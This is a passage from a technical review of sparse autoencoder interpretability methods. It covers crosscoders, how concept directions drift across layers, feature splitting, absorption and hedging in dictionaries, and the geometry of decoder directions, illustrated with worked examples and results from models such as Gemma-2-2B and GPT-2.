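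Laptev and colleagues also removed a latent's matched predecessor and checked whether the latent stopped firing. It stopped much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one picked at random from the five closest, and predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because subtracting a vector from the stream before a layer also subtracts it from the stream after that layer. A later latent with nearly the same direction will therefore weaken unless the layer compensates.

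### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by giving each latent one activation for all layers but a separate decoder direction at each. In the version that reads every layer,

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} f + b^{(l)} .$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}$ is what latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction at layer $l$. Its length can differ from layer to layer, so a latent can matter a lot at layer 4 and hardly at all at layer 15. Other versions read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones.

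Anthropic researchers proposed the crosscoder in 2024. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of that work, a crosscoder for an 18-layer model reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, although at large scale it needed about twice the training compute to match their loss. This suggests that separate SAEs waste latents relearning the same things. Many crosscoder latents had substantial weight across most layers, but their directions drifted from one layer to the next.

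If a crosscoder latent has decoder weight at most layers, its activation value helps to reconstruct the residual stream at many depths. As with a cross-layer transcoder, this doesn't show that the concept has the same direction at each layer. It also doesn't show that one early computation produced the concept. According to the Anthropic report, several layers might build the feature together, or an early layer might form it and later layers amplify it. And if two different properties always occurred together, one at layer 3 and the other at layer 12, a crosscoder could represent both with one latent instead of two.

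Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design and abandoned it for a related reason. It gives each latent only one activation for all layers, so it can't show a latent switching on or off between layers.

### Following a concept without a dictionary

Researchers can also measure a concept's direction directly, without an SAE. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, took sentences that express a concept and matched sentences that don't, and compared their average activations at each layer. The normalised difference between the averages is the concept's direction at that layer. To measure how separable the two groups are, Henry divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread within the groups:

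$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(l)} - \bar h_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}} .$$

Here $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average activations of the two groups, and each trace is the total variance within a group. A "concept allocation zone" is the stretch of layers around one peak of this curve.

Henry studied seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) in 35 models from 8 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and found an average of 2.20 zones per concept per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separability of temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. For concepts with a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine between the directions at the two peaks ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Random directions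 would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two directions are related but far from identical.

The zones deserve less weight than the cosines. They cover every layer by construction, so being inside one means little. None of the framework's seven predictions was confirmed, including that shallow directions would resemble the embeddings of related words. Henry also withdrew an earlier claim that the direction changes abruptly between zones, after a check showed that zone boundaries and changes of direction coincide no more often than by chance. The data can't show whether a model has two separate encodings of a concept or one that turns gradually.

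*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracked the directions of 17 concepts within zones of layers in 29 models. The cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.5 for 91.5% of concept-model pairs. With estimation noise alone, the average would have been about 0.97. The study didn't use an SAE, so a dictionary relabelling the concepts can't explain the change in direction.

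Ordinary drift between layers might explain it, though. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tracked the vectors of mathematical concepts in four models and found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers. If each step turns the vector in a new direction, a cosine of 0.89 per layer compounds to about 0.28 over 11 steps, roughly the length of an average zone in a 26-layer model. Control pseudo-concepts drifted at the same rate as the real ones, so the drift seems to be a property of the residual stream and not of particular concepts.

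Much of the drift is also common to all the concepts. The study fitted one linear map between two layers on 75% of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the other 25%. For layers four apart, the cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when assuming the vectors did not change. The similarities among concepts hardly changed from layer to layer. However, the vectors at every layer came from the same texts, so shared sampling noise may have inflated the agreement.

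*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found the same pattern in steering directions, vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Directions for the same property became nearly perpendicular across layers, but the directions within each layer kept their relations to one another. One exception, a direction built from descriptions of a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

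### Has the concept moved, or has its label changed?

The cosine between a concept's directions at two layers can fall even when the model hasn't erased the old direction. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the stream and the next layer adds (0, 0.5) whenever the concept is present. The total is now (1, 0.5), and its cosine with the original is 0.89, the figure for neighbouring layers in the study of mathematical concepts. If each of 11 layers adds a new perpendicular component half as long as the total so far, the cosine falls to 0.29 because the total becomes 3.4 times as long while the original component stays intact.

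The model may have replaced the old direction, added to it, or left it alone while the next dictionary assigned a new latent. Measuring the unnormalised projection of later activations onto the old direction would distinguish replacement from addition. Henry's cosines use normalised directions, so they can't show this. The ablation results offer a hint. Henry reports that in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models the direction persists through later layers, so removing it works about equally well at any of those layers. In Qwen and Gemma models, the choice of layer matters more.

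To detect relabelling, one would compare the directions and the firing of the same pair of latents:

| Decoder directions at the two layers | Firing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | On the same tokens | The concept and its latent both persisted |
| Similar | One fires on only some of the other's tokens | The dictionaries divide an unchanged direction differently |
| Different | On the same tokens | The model moved the concept or added to it |
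| Different | On different tokens | Probably two different concepts |

Balcells and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of measure but leave it to later work. Laptev and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to fire together. This gives some support to matching latents by direction, but it isn't enough to work out the share of latents in each row.

Over ten or more layers, the directions measured without a dictionary change a great deal, so the model itself must cause much of the change. Between neighbouring layers, the concept vectors hardly move, with cosines of about 0.9, yet more than half of GPT-2 small's latents appear or disappear. That is far more turnover than such a small change of direction would suggest, so most of it is probably the dictionaries relabelling the same concepts. The effects of L0 and dictionary width also support this. The judgment is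 rough, mainly because the concept vectors are averages over many texts for fairly broad concepts, and a model may create and discard narrow features much faster.

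## Splitting and absorption where the right answer is known

When a concept appears in several latents, researchers usually can't tell whether the model or the SAE split it, because no one has a list of the model's features. They can tell with constructed data, because they chose the features themselves, and often with labelled data, where they know some fact about every input, such as a word's first letter.

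### A thousand latents for two features

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues first described it in 2023, when they found that wider dictionaries often learned more specific versions of a narrow dictionary's latents. For example, a latent for mathematics might be replaced by one for algebra and one for geometry. Such a split does not by itself establish that the model represents algebra and geometry separately, or that the narrow dictionary merely had too few latents to capture both.

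Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give an example where that conclusion would be wrong. They scattered data points in a 100-dimensional space around two centres, μ and −μ, each at distance 2 from the origin, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The two clouds barely overlap, so the data has two features in any ordinary sense, and the ideal dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. An SAE with only two latents learned roughly this dictionary over a range of penalty strengths.

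Makelov and colleagues then compared the ideal dictionary with an untrained one whose 1,000 latent directions were random points from the same distribution. They tuned only its overall scale. This random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty strength they tried, up to the point where the two-latent dictionary hardly fires. When they trained SAEs with many latents on the same data, those SAEs also used many latents.

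The average squared length of a data point is 104, of which 4 comes from the centre and 100 from the noise. Two latents that point along μ and −μ can reconstruct only the component on that line, which accounts for 5 of the 104, so they leave an average squared error of at least 99. With a thousand scattered directions, a few will point roughly the same way as the noise in any given data point, so the extra latents lower the loss by fitting noise.

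So an SAE can split a feature that has no finer structure, which means that a split alone isn't evidence of a finer distinction in the model. This example is extreme, because noise makes up 96% of the squared length, and some splits in real models surely do reflect such distinctions.

### How absorption lowers the penalty

Feature absorption is a less visible kind of splitting. A general latent stays in the dictionary and seems to work, but it fails to activate wherever a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

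Suppose a model represents the feature "starts with S" along a direction w₁ and the word "short" along a direction w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. "Short" starts with S, so w₂ never appears without w₁. Half of all tokens have neither feature, 40% have only w₁, and 10% have both. The table gives the activations of two latents in two possible dictionaries.

| Input | Probability | Separate latents | With absorption |
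|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| w₁ | 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the first dictionary, the latents write w₁ and w₂. In the second, they write w₁ and w₁ + w₂, so when the "short" latent is active it supplies the S direction itself and the general latent can stay off. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The average sum of activations is 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 in the first and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 in the second. Their losses therefore differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the second dictionary, the one with absorption.

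The reduction is smaller if decoder directions are kept at length one, as is usual. The vector w₁ + w₂ has length √2, so a single latent would have to fire at about 1.41 to produce it. The average sum is then 0.4 + 0.141, or about 0.54, still below 0.6. A penalty that counts active latents doesn't depend on how strongly they fire, so it falls from 0.6 to 0.5 either way.

Training doesn't have to stumble on this solution, because it can get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues' proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent reads with w₁ − δw₂, and the specific one writes w₂ + δw₁. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and with the probabilities above the penalty is

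$$0.4 + 0.1\,(2 - \delta) = 0.6 - 0.1\,\delta .$$

Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. If the decoder directions have unit length, the last term becomes 0.1 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which also falls all the way as δ goes from 0 to 1.

In this example the model has one direction for "starts with S" and adds the same amount of it for every S word. The dictionary has two latents that write this direction, but it could have 101 if a hundred common S words each had their own latent, with no change in the model. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, looking at the words on which the general latent fires wouldn't reveal the words it misses.

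Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature appeared only together with another, the specific latent absorbed the general one. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 with both features at full strength, and didn't fire at all when the general feature dropped to 0.75. If 5% of the specific feature's occurrences came without the general one, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. So absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy, which matters because few concepts in language nest perfectly.

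### Too few latents

Absorption requires the SAE to have a latent for each feature. When the dictionary is too narrow for that, the SAE tends to merge correlated features into one latent, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging.

The two features from the last example show why. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent, which reads and writes along the same direction. If it points along w₁, it reconstructs the S direction perfectly but misses w₂ on 10% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.076, when the latent tilts about 13 degrees towards w₂, so that its direction contains 0.24 times as much of w₂ as of w₁. The latent now writes a little of "short" on every S word, but squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on two features that occurred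 in the same 4 to 1 ratio, and it mixed in about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one.

The autoencoder also mixes negatively correlated features, but with a negative sign. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated without forming a strict hierarchy. For hierarchical or negatively correlated features, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

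To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the movement expected for random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the excess movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute those links use.

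Widening a dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging.

### Too few latents at once

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire on each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built activations from five perpendicular features, with two present on average. One of the five was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with. When they made the correlations negative, the components became negative too.

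In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary here.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but it does less damage. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. Starting with an L0 that was too high and lowering it to 11 during training gave the right features, while starting too low and raising it left many of them wrong.

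Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a way to find a suitable L0 without knowing the features. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions overlap more. In the constructed data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 found this way matched the one at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. This seems plausible, though a real model may not have a single correct L0, since its features presumably range from strong to barely present.

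Hedging and a low L0 also make concepts look spread out, but in a different way from absorption. They mix a small amount of each feature into the decoder directions of many latents that are mainly about something else. Counting every latent that overlaps with a concept's direction would therefore overestimate the concept's spread.

In all these experiments, each feature has a single direction by construction. They show that an SAE can spread a feature across several directions even when the model represents it with only one, but measuring how often this happens requires a trained model.

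### The first-letter task

Language models process tokens rather than letters, so a model that can spell must have learned which letter each token starts with. Chanin and colleagues used first-letter identification as a test because the correct label is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. For each probe, they then searched every Gemma Scope dictionary for the latent with the closest encoder direction.

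For every letter, one or two latents clearly stood out, but none of the dictionaries classified the words as well as the probes did. In dictionaries with a low L0, the latents rarely fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. In dictionaries with a high L0, they missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

One latent at layer 3, in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on. The latent didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

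The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent typically did on S words, so it added a similar amount along the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this latent on "short", the model's preference for S over other letters dropped far more than when they removed any other latent. When they repeated the test after deleting the S direction from the latent, the effect almost disappeared. The latent's effect on the model's preference for S therefore came mostly from its component along the general S direction.

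This is the clearest case in a trained model of an SAE spreading out something that the model represents in one place. It also shows that a small cosine can be misleading, because someone looking for S latents by direction would probably ignore a value of 0.12.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues first found each letter's main latents, then collected the words on which all of them were silent and the probe was right. They counted a word as a case of absorption if it met two conditions:

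- The latent with the largest effect on the spelling had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
- Its effect exceeded the next latent's by at least 1.0, measured as the change in the correct letter's score relative to the average of the other letters.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It rose as the dictionary got wider and as L0 fell, but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

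Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and the first, for cosine similarity, is very low. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the cosines of random directions typically vary by about 0.02 around zero, so roughly one random direction in nine would pass. The test therefore relies mainly on the second condition, which shows that a latent matters for spelling but not that it matters because of its S component. They describe the extra check of that component only for "short".

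They nevertheless think that the metric underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the main latent fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it will answer, and removing latents at the original word has little effect.

### How many latents it takes to classify a concept

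Chanin and colleagues also counted the main latents for each letter with k-sparse probes, which may use only k latents. If going from k to k + 1 raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. At layer 0, one dictionary had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L, and using both clearly improved the score. For N, adding latents beyond the first barely changed the score. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a low L0.

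By this measure, most letters are concentrated. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found an average of about 1.1 main latents per letter. Yet the absorption rate in the same SAEs was 19%. A sparse probe misses most of this absorption because each absorbing latent handles only a word or two, so adding it barely changes the probe's overall score. A concept can therefore have one main latent and many smaller ones that matter only on particular words.

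That tail may help explain why SAEs do badly as classifiers. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs were worse than simple linear probes at detecting concepts, both on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data, even when the probes had very few training examples. Chanin and colleagues suspect that absorption and hedging are among the main causes. The information is still in the activations, since a linear probe can read it, but a handful of latents doesn't capture all of it.

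### One attribute in ten latents

Makelov and colleagues report a stranger kind of splitting in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out how the model does this and found that, among other things, it represents whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. This attribute has only two values, so two latents, or even one, should be enough to capture it.

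The SAEs split position into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same position value, the sets hardly overlapped, and Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in them. By contrast, the lowercase and uppercase latents for L split the concept by letter case, which is easy to recognise. SAEs trained from different random seeds or on different data learned position latents that were more similar than chance would predict, so the split doesn't come purely from fitting random details of one training run.

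This splitting resembles the example with two noisy clouds, which Makelov and colleagues built to reproduce it. But these SAEs read the queries of one attention head, the vectors that determine which earlier words the head attends to, rather than the residual stream. They also trained only on sentences of this type, so they had many spare latents and few other things to represent. An SAE trained on ordinary text may be less likely to split such a minor attribute so finely.

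The same activations carry information about both names in the sentence, and the model uses both, but the SAEs mostly missed the repeated name. Over a wide range of training settings, they learned reasonably good latents for up to 85% of the names that the model should give as the answer, and for no more than about 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the repeated names are slightly shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the vectors for the answer names, the SAEs found more of the repeated ones. So a concept can have too few latents for reasons that have little to do with whether the model uses it.

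### Changing the training objective

If absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, changing the objective should reduce it. Matryoshka SAEs change the objective by requiring each of several nested dictionaries to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the general S latent did not activate on "short", a small inner dictionary with no "short" latent would lose the S direction on that word, so the gain in sparsity would come with a reconstruction error.

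Jin and colleagues propose a penalty called cross-sample consistency regularisation (C²R), which is computed over many tokens together. An ordinary penalty treats each token separately, so it doesn't depend on whether the same latent handles a feature every time. Suppose a feature appears with strength 1 on 100 tokens. If one latent handles them all, its activations add up to 100. If ten latents handle ten tokens each, the total is still 100. C²R instead takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and adds up the results. One latent gives √100 = 10, while ten latents give 10 × √10, or about 32.

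Applying this penalty to every pair of latents would push unrelated features together. C²R therefore pairs each latent only with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine between the two directions, so the penalty is zero for perpendicular latents. When Jin and colleagues removed the cosine factor, the SAE's reconstructions became much worse.

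They compared four methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 100 and five training runs each. The baseline, Batch TopK, is a TopK SAE that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. OrtSAE penalizes decoder directions that are too similar. The reconstruction score measures how well replacing the activations with the SAE's output preserves the model's predictions, with 1 meaning no change.

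| Method | Absorption rate | Main latents per letter | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

C²R cut absorption to about a third of the baseline with no loss of reconstruction. Matryoshka cut it to about a fifth, the lowest in the table, but its reconstruction score fell by 0.0024. That drop seems small given the reduction in absorption, though Jin and colleagues treat it as a serious drawback. At layer 20, the Matryoshka SAE had a better reconstruction score than C²R. The evidence that C²R reduces splitting is weaker, because the baseline was already close to one latent per letter and the confidence intervals overlap.

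The gains carried over to Llama-3-8B, where absorption fell from 15% with Batch TopK to 3% with Matryoshka and 4% with C²R. In Qwen3-8B, the baseline rate was only 0.7%, which left little room for improvement. It isn't clear why it was so low. Jin and colleagues measured both models only at layer 20, and the first letter may matter less at that depth in Qwen.

Most of the absorption measured in the standard SAEs probably came from the training objective, not from the model. In these comparisons, every method used the same activations, and only the objective differed. If the model itself had divided "starts with S" among many directions, a different penalty probably could not have gathered most of the missing words back into one latent while reconstructing the activations about as well.

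Both remedies have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they suffer from hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two. In a constructed example with one general and three specific features, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the full weight made the two effects almost cancel.

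In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five nested dictionaries and gave each one about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This SAE did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on splitting, sparse probing and a test of targeted interventions, while absorption stayed low. On a second intervention test, which should measure much the same thing, SAEs with more weight on the inner dictionaries did better, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why the two tests disagreed. They don't expect any single setting to remove both problems for every feature.

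Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may merge latents that ought to stay separate, such as those for "cat" and "dog", if their directions are similar. Their mathematical guarantee also applies only once absorption passes a certain level, above which the combined activation penalty rises with absorption. They found that 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined met that condition. Chanin and colleagues had earlier hoped that meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into parts, might help with absorption.

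### What the labels leave out

A labelled test can only show how a dictionary treats the concepts that people have chosen to label. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes a crucial modelling decision and regard it as a central limitation of their method. They based their choice on an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 small solves the task, but few tasks have been studied that closely.

A concept can look scattered even when the dictionary is correct, if the label doesn't match how the model divides things up. The black and white labels in the Othello example were such a mismatch, and the two latents for L could be another. They count as a split if the concept is "starts with L", but not if the model treats lowercase and uppercase as separate things. Makelov and colleagues point out that even the ten position latents may not be a mistake, since the sparsest description of what the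 model computes may not include a two-valued attribute.

The probe has a similar limitation, because a linear probe for S words always returns one direction, even if the model has several. A high score shows that one direction is enough to classify the words, but not that the model uses only that direction. The "short" experiment goes further by removing the direction, which changes the spelling, but it tests only one word.

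First letters are also an unusual concept, so the 19% absorption rate for them isn't a reliable estimate for concepts in general. Many individual tokens have their own latents, which can absorb the general first-letter latent. It is also clear whether a token starts with S. If a latent for dishonesty didn't activate on a sentence, researchers might not agree on whether it should have, so they couldn't calculate an absorption rate in the same way. The 19% figure could be too high or too low for the concepts people most want to detect.

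## How a dictionary's directions are arranged in activation space

Researchers can find groups, near-duplicates and opposites among decoder directions without any labels, by computing the cosine between every pair. They need to know what cosine to expect between unrelated directions before they can judge whether a given value is high.

### How similar unrelated directions are

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of about 1/√n. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the typical size is 1/48, or about 0.02. If the directions in a dictionary of 16,384 latents were random, the highest cosine among its 134 million pairs would be about 0.12, so a cosine of 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce.

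This baseline assumes that a random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and latents that merely followed this variation would have higher cosines even if they shared no concept. If the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, for example, the typical cosine would be 0.1. Cosines of 0.1 or 0.2 are therefore hard to interpret, but 0.7 is well above chance under either assumption.

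### Latents that share part of a direction

Suppose several latents share a direction c of length one, and each adds a part of its own with length s, perpendicular to c and to the other latents' parts. The dot product of any two is 1 and each has a squared length of 1 + s², so their cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{1+s^2} .$$

With s = 1, this gives 0.5, the value for the comma and question-mark latents. With s = 0.5 it gives 0.8, and with s = 2 it gives 0.2. Ten latents with s = 0.5 span ten dimensions, yet 80% of each one's squared length lies along c. So when an SAE splits a concept, the resulting latents may still point in much the same direction.

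Two latents can point in similar directions without being pieces of one split feature. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 could be pieces of one feature that the SAE has split, or they could represent "cat" and "dog", which the model stores separately along overlapping directions.

### Latents that fire together

Li and colleagues tested whether latents that fire in the same texts also point in similar directions. They used a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents fired in each block of 256 tokens. From these records alone, they sorted the latents into groups that tend to fire in the same blocks. With two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split mainly into one for dialogue and short messages and one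 for scientific papers.

They then compared these groups with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they regrouped the latents using only cosines and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its decoder direction, and it beat a classifier given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

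These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the pattern is. With 16,000 latents, even a weak link between firing and direction would be many standard deviations from zero. The blocks are also so long that two latents count as firing together if one fires on a variable name and the other on a bracket 200 tokens later, so the groups correspond more closely to subjects than to concepts.

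Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that fire on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They linked pairs of latents that fired together often relative to how often either fired, then dropped the weaker links until no group had more than 200 latents. One group in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a central latent that fires in every case, and others that distinguish phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent fires more strongly than the "all of" latent on "many of", but less strongly on "almost all of".

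Here several latents together represent how much of a group the text is talking about, and no single latent does so alone. But the groups of latents became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries got wider, so at least some of this joint activity depends on dictionary size. Clarke and colleagues also grouped latents by which ones fire together, so the latents in a group may not be close together in activation space.

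Li and colleagues also looked for a finer regularity, in which different pairs of decoder directions are separated by the same vector. If the model adds the same vector whenever a word is feminine, the step from "king" to "queen" should match the step from "man" to "woman". They found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, they traced the problem to directions unrelated to meaning, including one that mainly tracked word length, and the steps matched much more clearly once they removed these directions. But their method looks for whatever best separates known types of word pair, so it was bound to improve the match somewhat. They applied it to activations, not decoder directions, so the search gives little evidence that decoder directions differ by shared steps.

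### The overall shape

Li and colleagues measured the variance of a dictionary's decoder directions along their principal components, which are perpendicular axes ordered from most variance to least. Over the first 100 axes, the variance fell roughly as a power law, with the variance along axis k proportional to k raised to a fixed power. The power was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. If the directions filled the space evenly, the variance would be about the same along every axis and the power would be close to 0.

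With the layer 12 power of −0.47, the hundredth axis has about 11% as much variance as the first. With the power of −0.25 near either end of the model, it has about 32%. The directions are therefore more concentrated in the middle of the model, but they still spread across many axes. One way to count effective dimensions is to divide the square of the summed variances by the sum of the squared variances. By this measure, 100 axes that followed the layer 12 power law exactly would be equivalent to about 70 axes of equal variance, compared with about 93 near either end of the model.

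Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. The dictionary could also contribute, because this calculation weights every latent equally, however rarely it fires. If an SAE has a thousand narrow latents for mathematics and only ten for cooking, the directions will vary most along the axes that matter for mathematics, even if the model treats the two subjects alike.

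In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs on several small models. They found that activations cluster around a mean direction, but the latents' encoder and decoder directions are nearly perpendicular to it, with median angles of about 88 to 94 degrees. Zhang and Wang explain that a latent that reads along the mean direction would fire on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

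That explanation is plausible, but chance alone would produce similar angles. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, a random direction is typically within about 2 degrees of perpendicular to any given direction. An SAE also adds a fixed bias vector to every reconstruction, which can supply the mean without any latent firing. The mean direction can make two activations look similar when they have little else in common, but it can't explain a high cosine between two latents.

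### Near-duplicate directions

Zhang and Wang also counted near-duplicates, which are latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on each input. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. The excess appeared in 71.5% of the SAEs.

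The number of near-duplicates varied widely between models. In ReLU dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and Wang counted about 148 near-duplicate pairs per latent in the dominant quarter for a one-layer model of simple stories, 21 for GPT-2 small and 3 for OPT-125M. These dictionaries and the rest of the ten types with the highest rates all took the output of an MLP layer as input, so near-duplicates may well be rarer in residual stream dictionaries.

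Near-duplicates can survive because the usual training objective doesn't penalise latents for sharing a decoder direction. Latents that share one but fire on different tokens, like the ten French ones, incur no more penalty than a single latent would. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. If two such latents also have nearly the same encoder direction, they fire on the same tokens, and the SAE can lower its penalty by replacing them with one latent that writes the sum of their directions. As expected, near-duplicate pairs often had quite different encoders, with an average encoder cosine of 0.43 in the dominant quarter and 0.66 in the other quarters.

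One pair of latents comes from a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. The first fires on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In one sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active. On one family of prompts, the two directions raised the score of the same target word by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61), and their effects on the output had a cosine of 0.94.

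By the formula above, a cosine of 0.74 corresponds to s = 0.59, so each latent still has a substantial part of its own. That part made little difference to the output on these prompts.

Clear cases of this kind seem to be a minority. In a broader analysis of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents fired at largely separate positions in 21.5% of pairs. In another 15.3%, one latent's positions fell largely within the other's, and the remaining 63% or so had intermediate overlap. Even the pairs that fire separately aren't all pieces of one concept, because "cat" and "dog" latents would also fire in different places. To tell whether two latents are pieces of one concept, researchers need an intervention like the one on "the" and "whose".

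### Latents that fire on much of the text

Some latents fire very often, although SAEs are meant to find sparse ones. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, called a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They found that dense latents tend to form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors by that of the decoder vectors, then kept each latent's highest product. The product is close to 1 when the two encoder vectors are nearly opposite and the two decoder vectors are too. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

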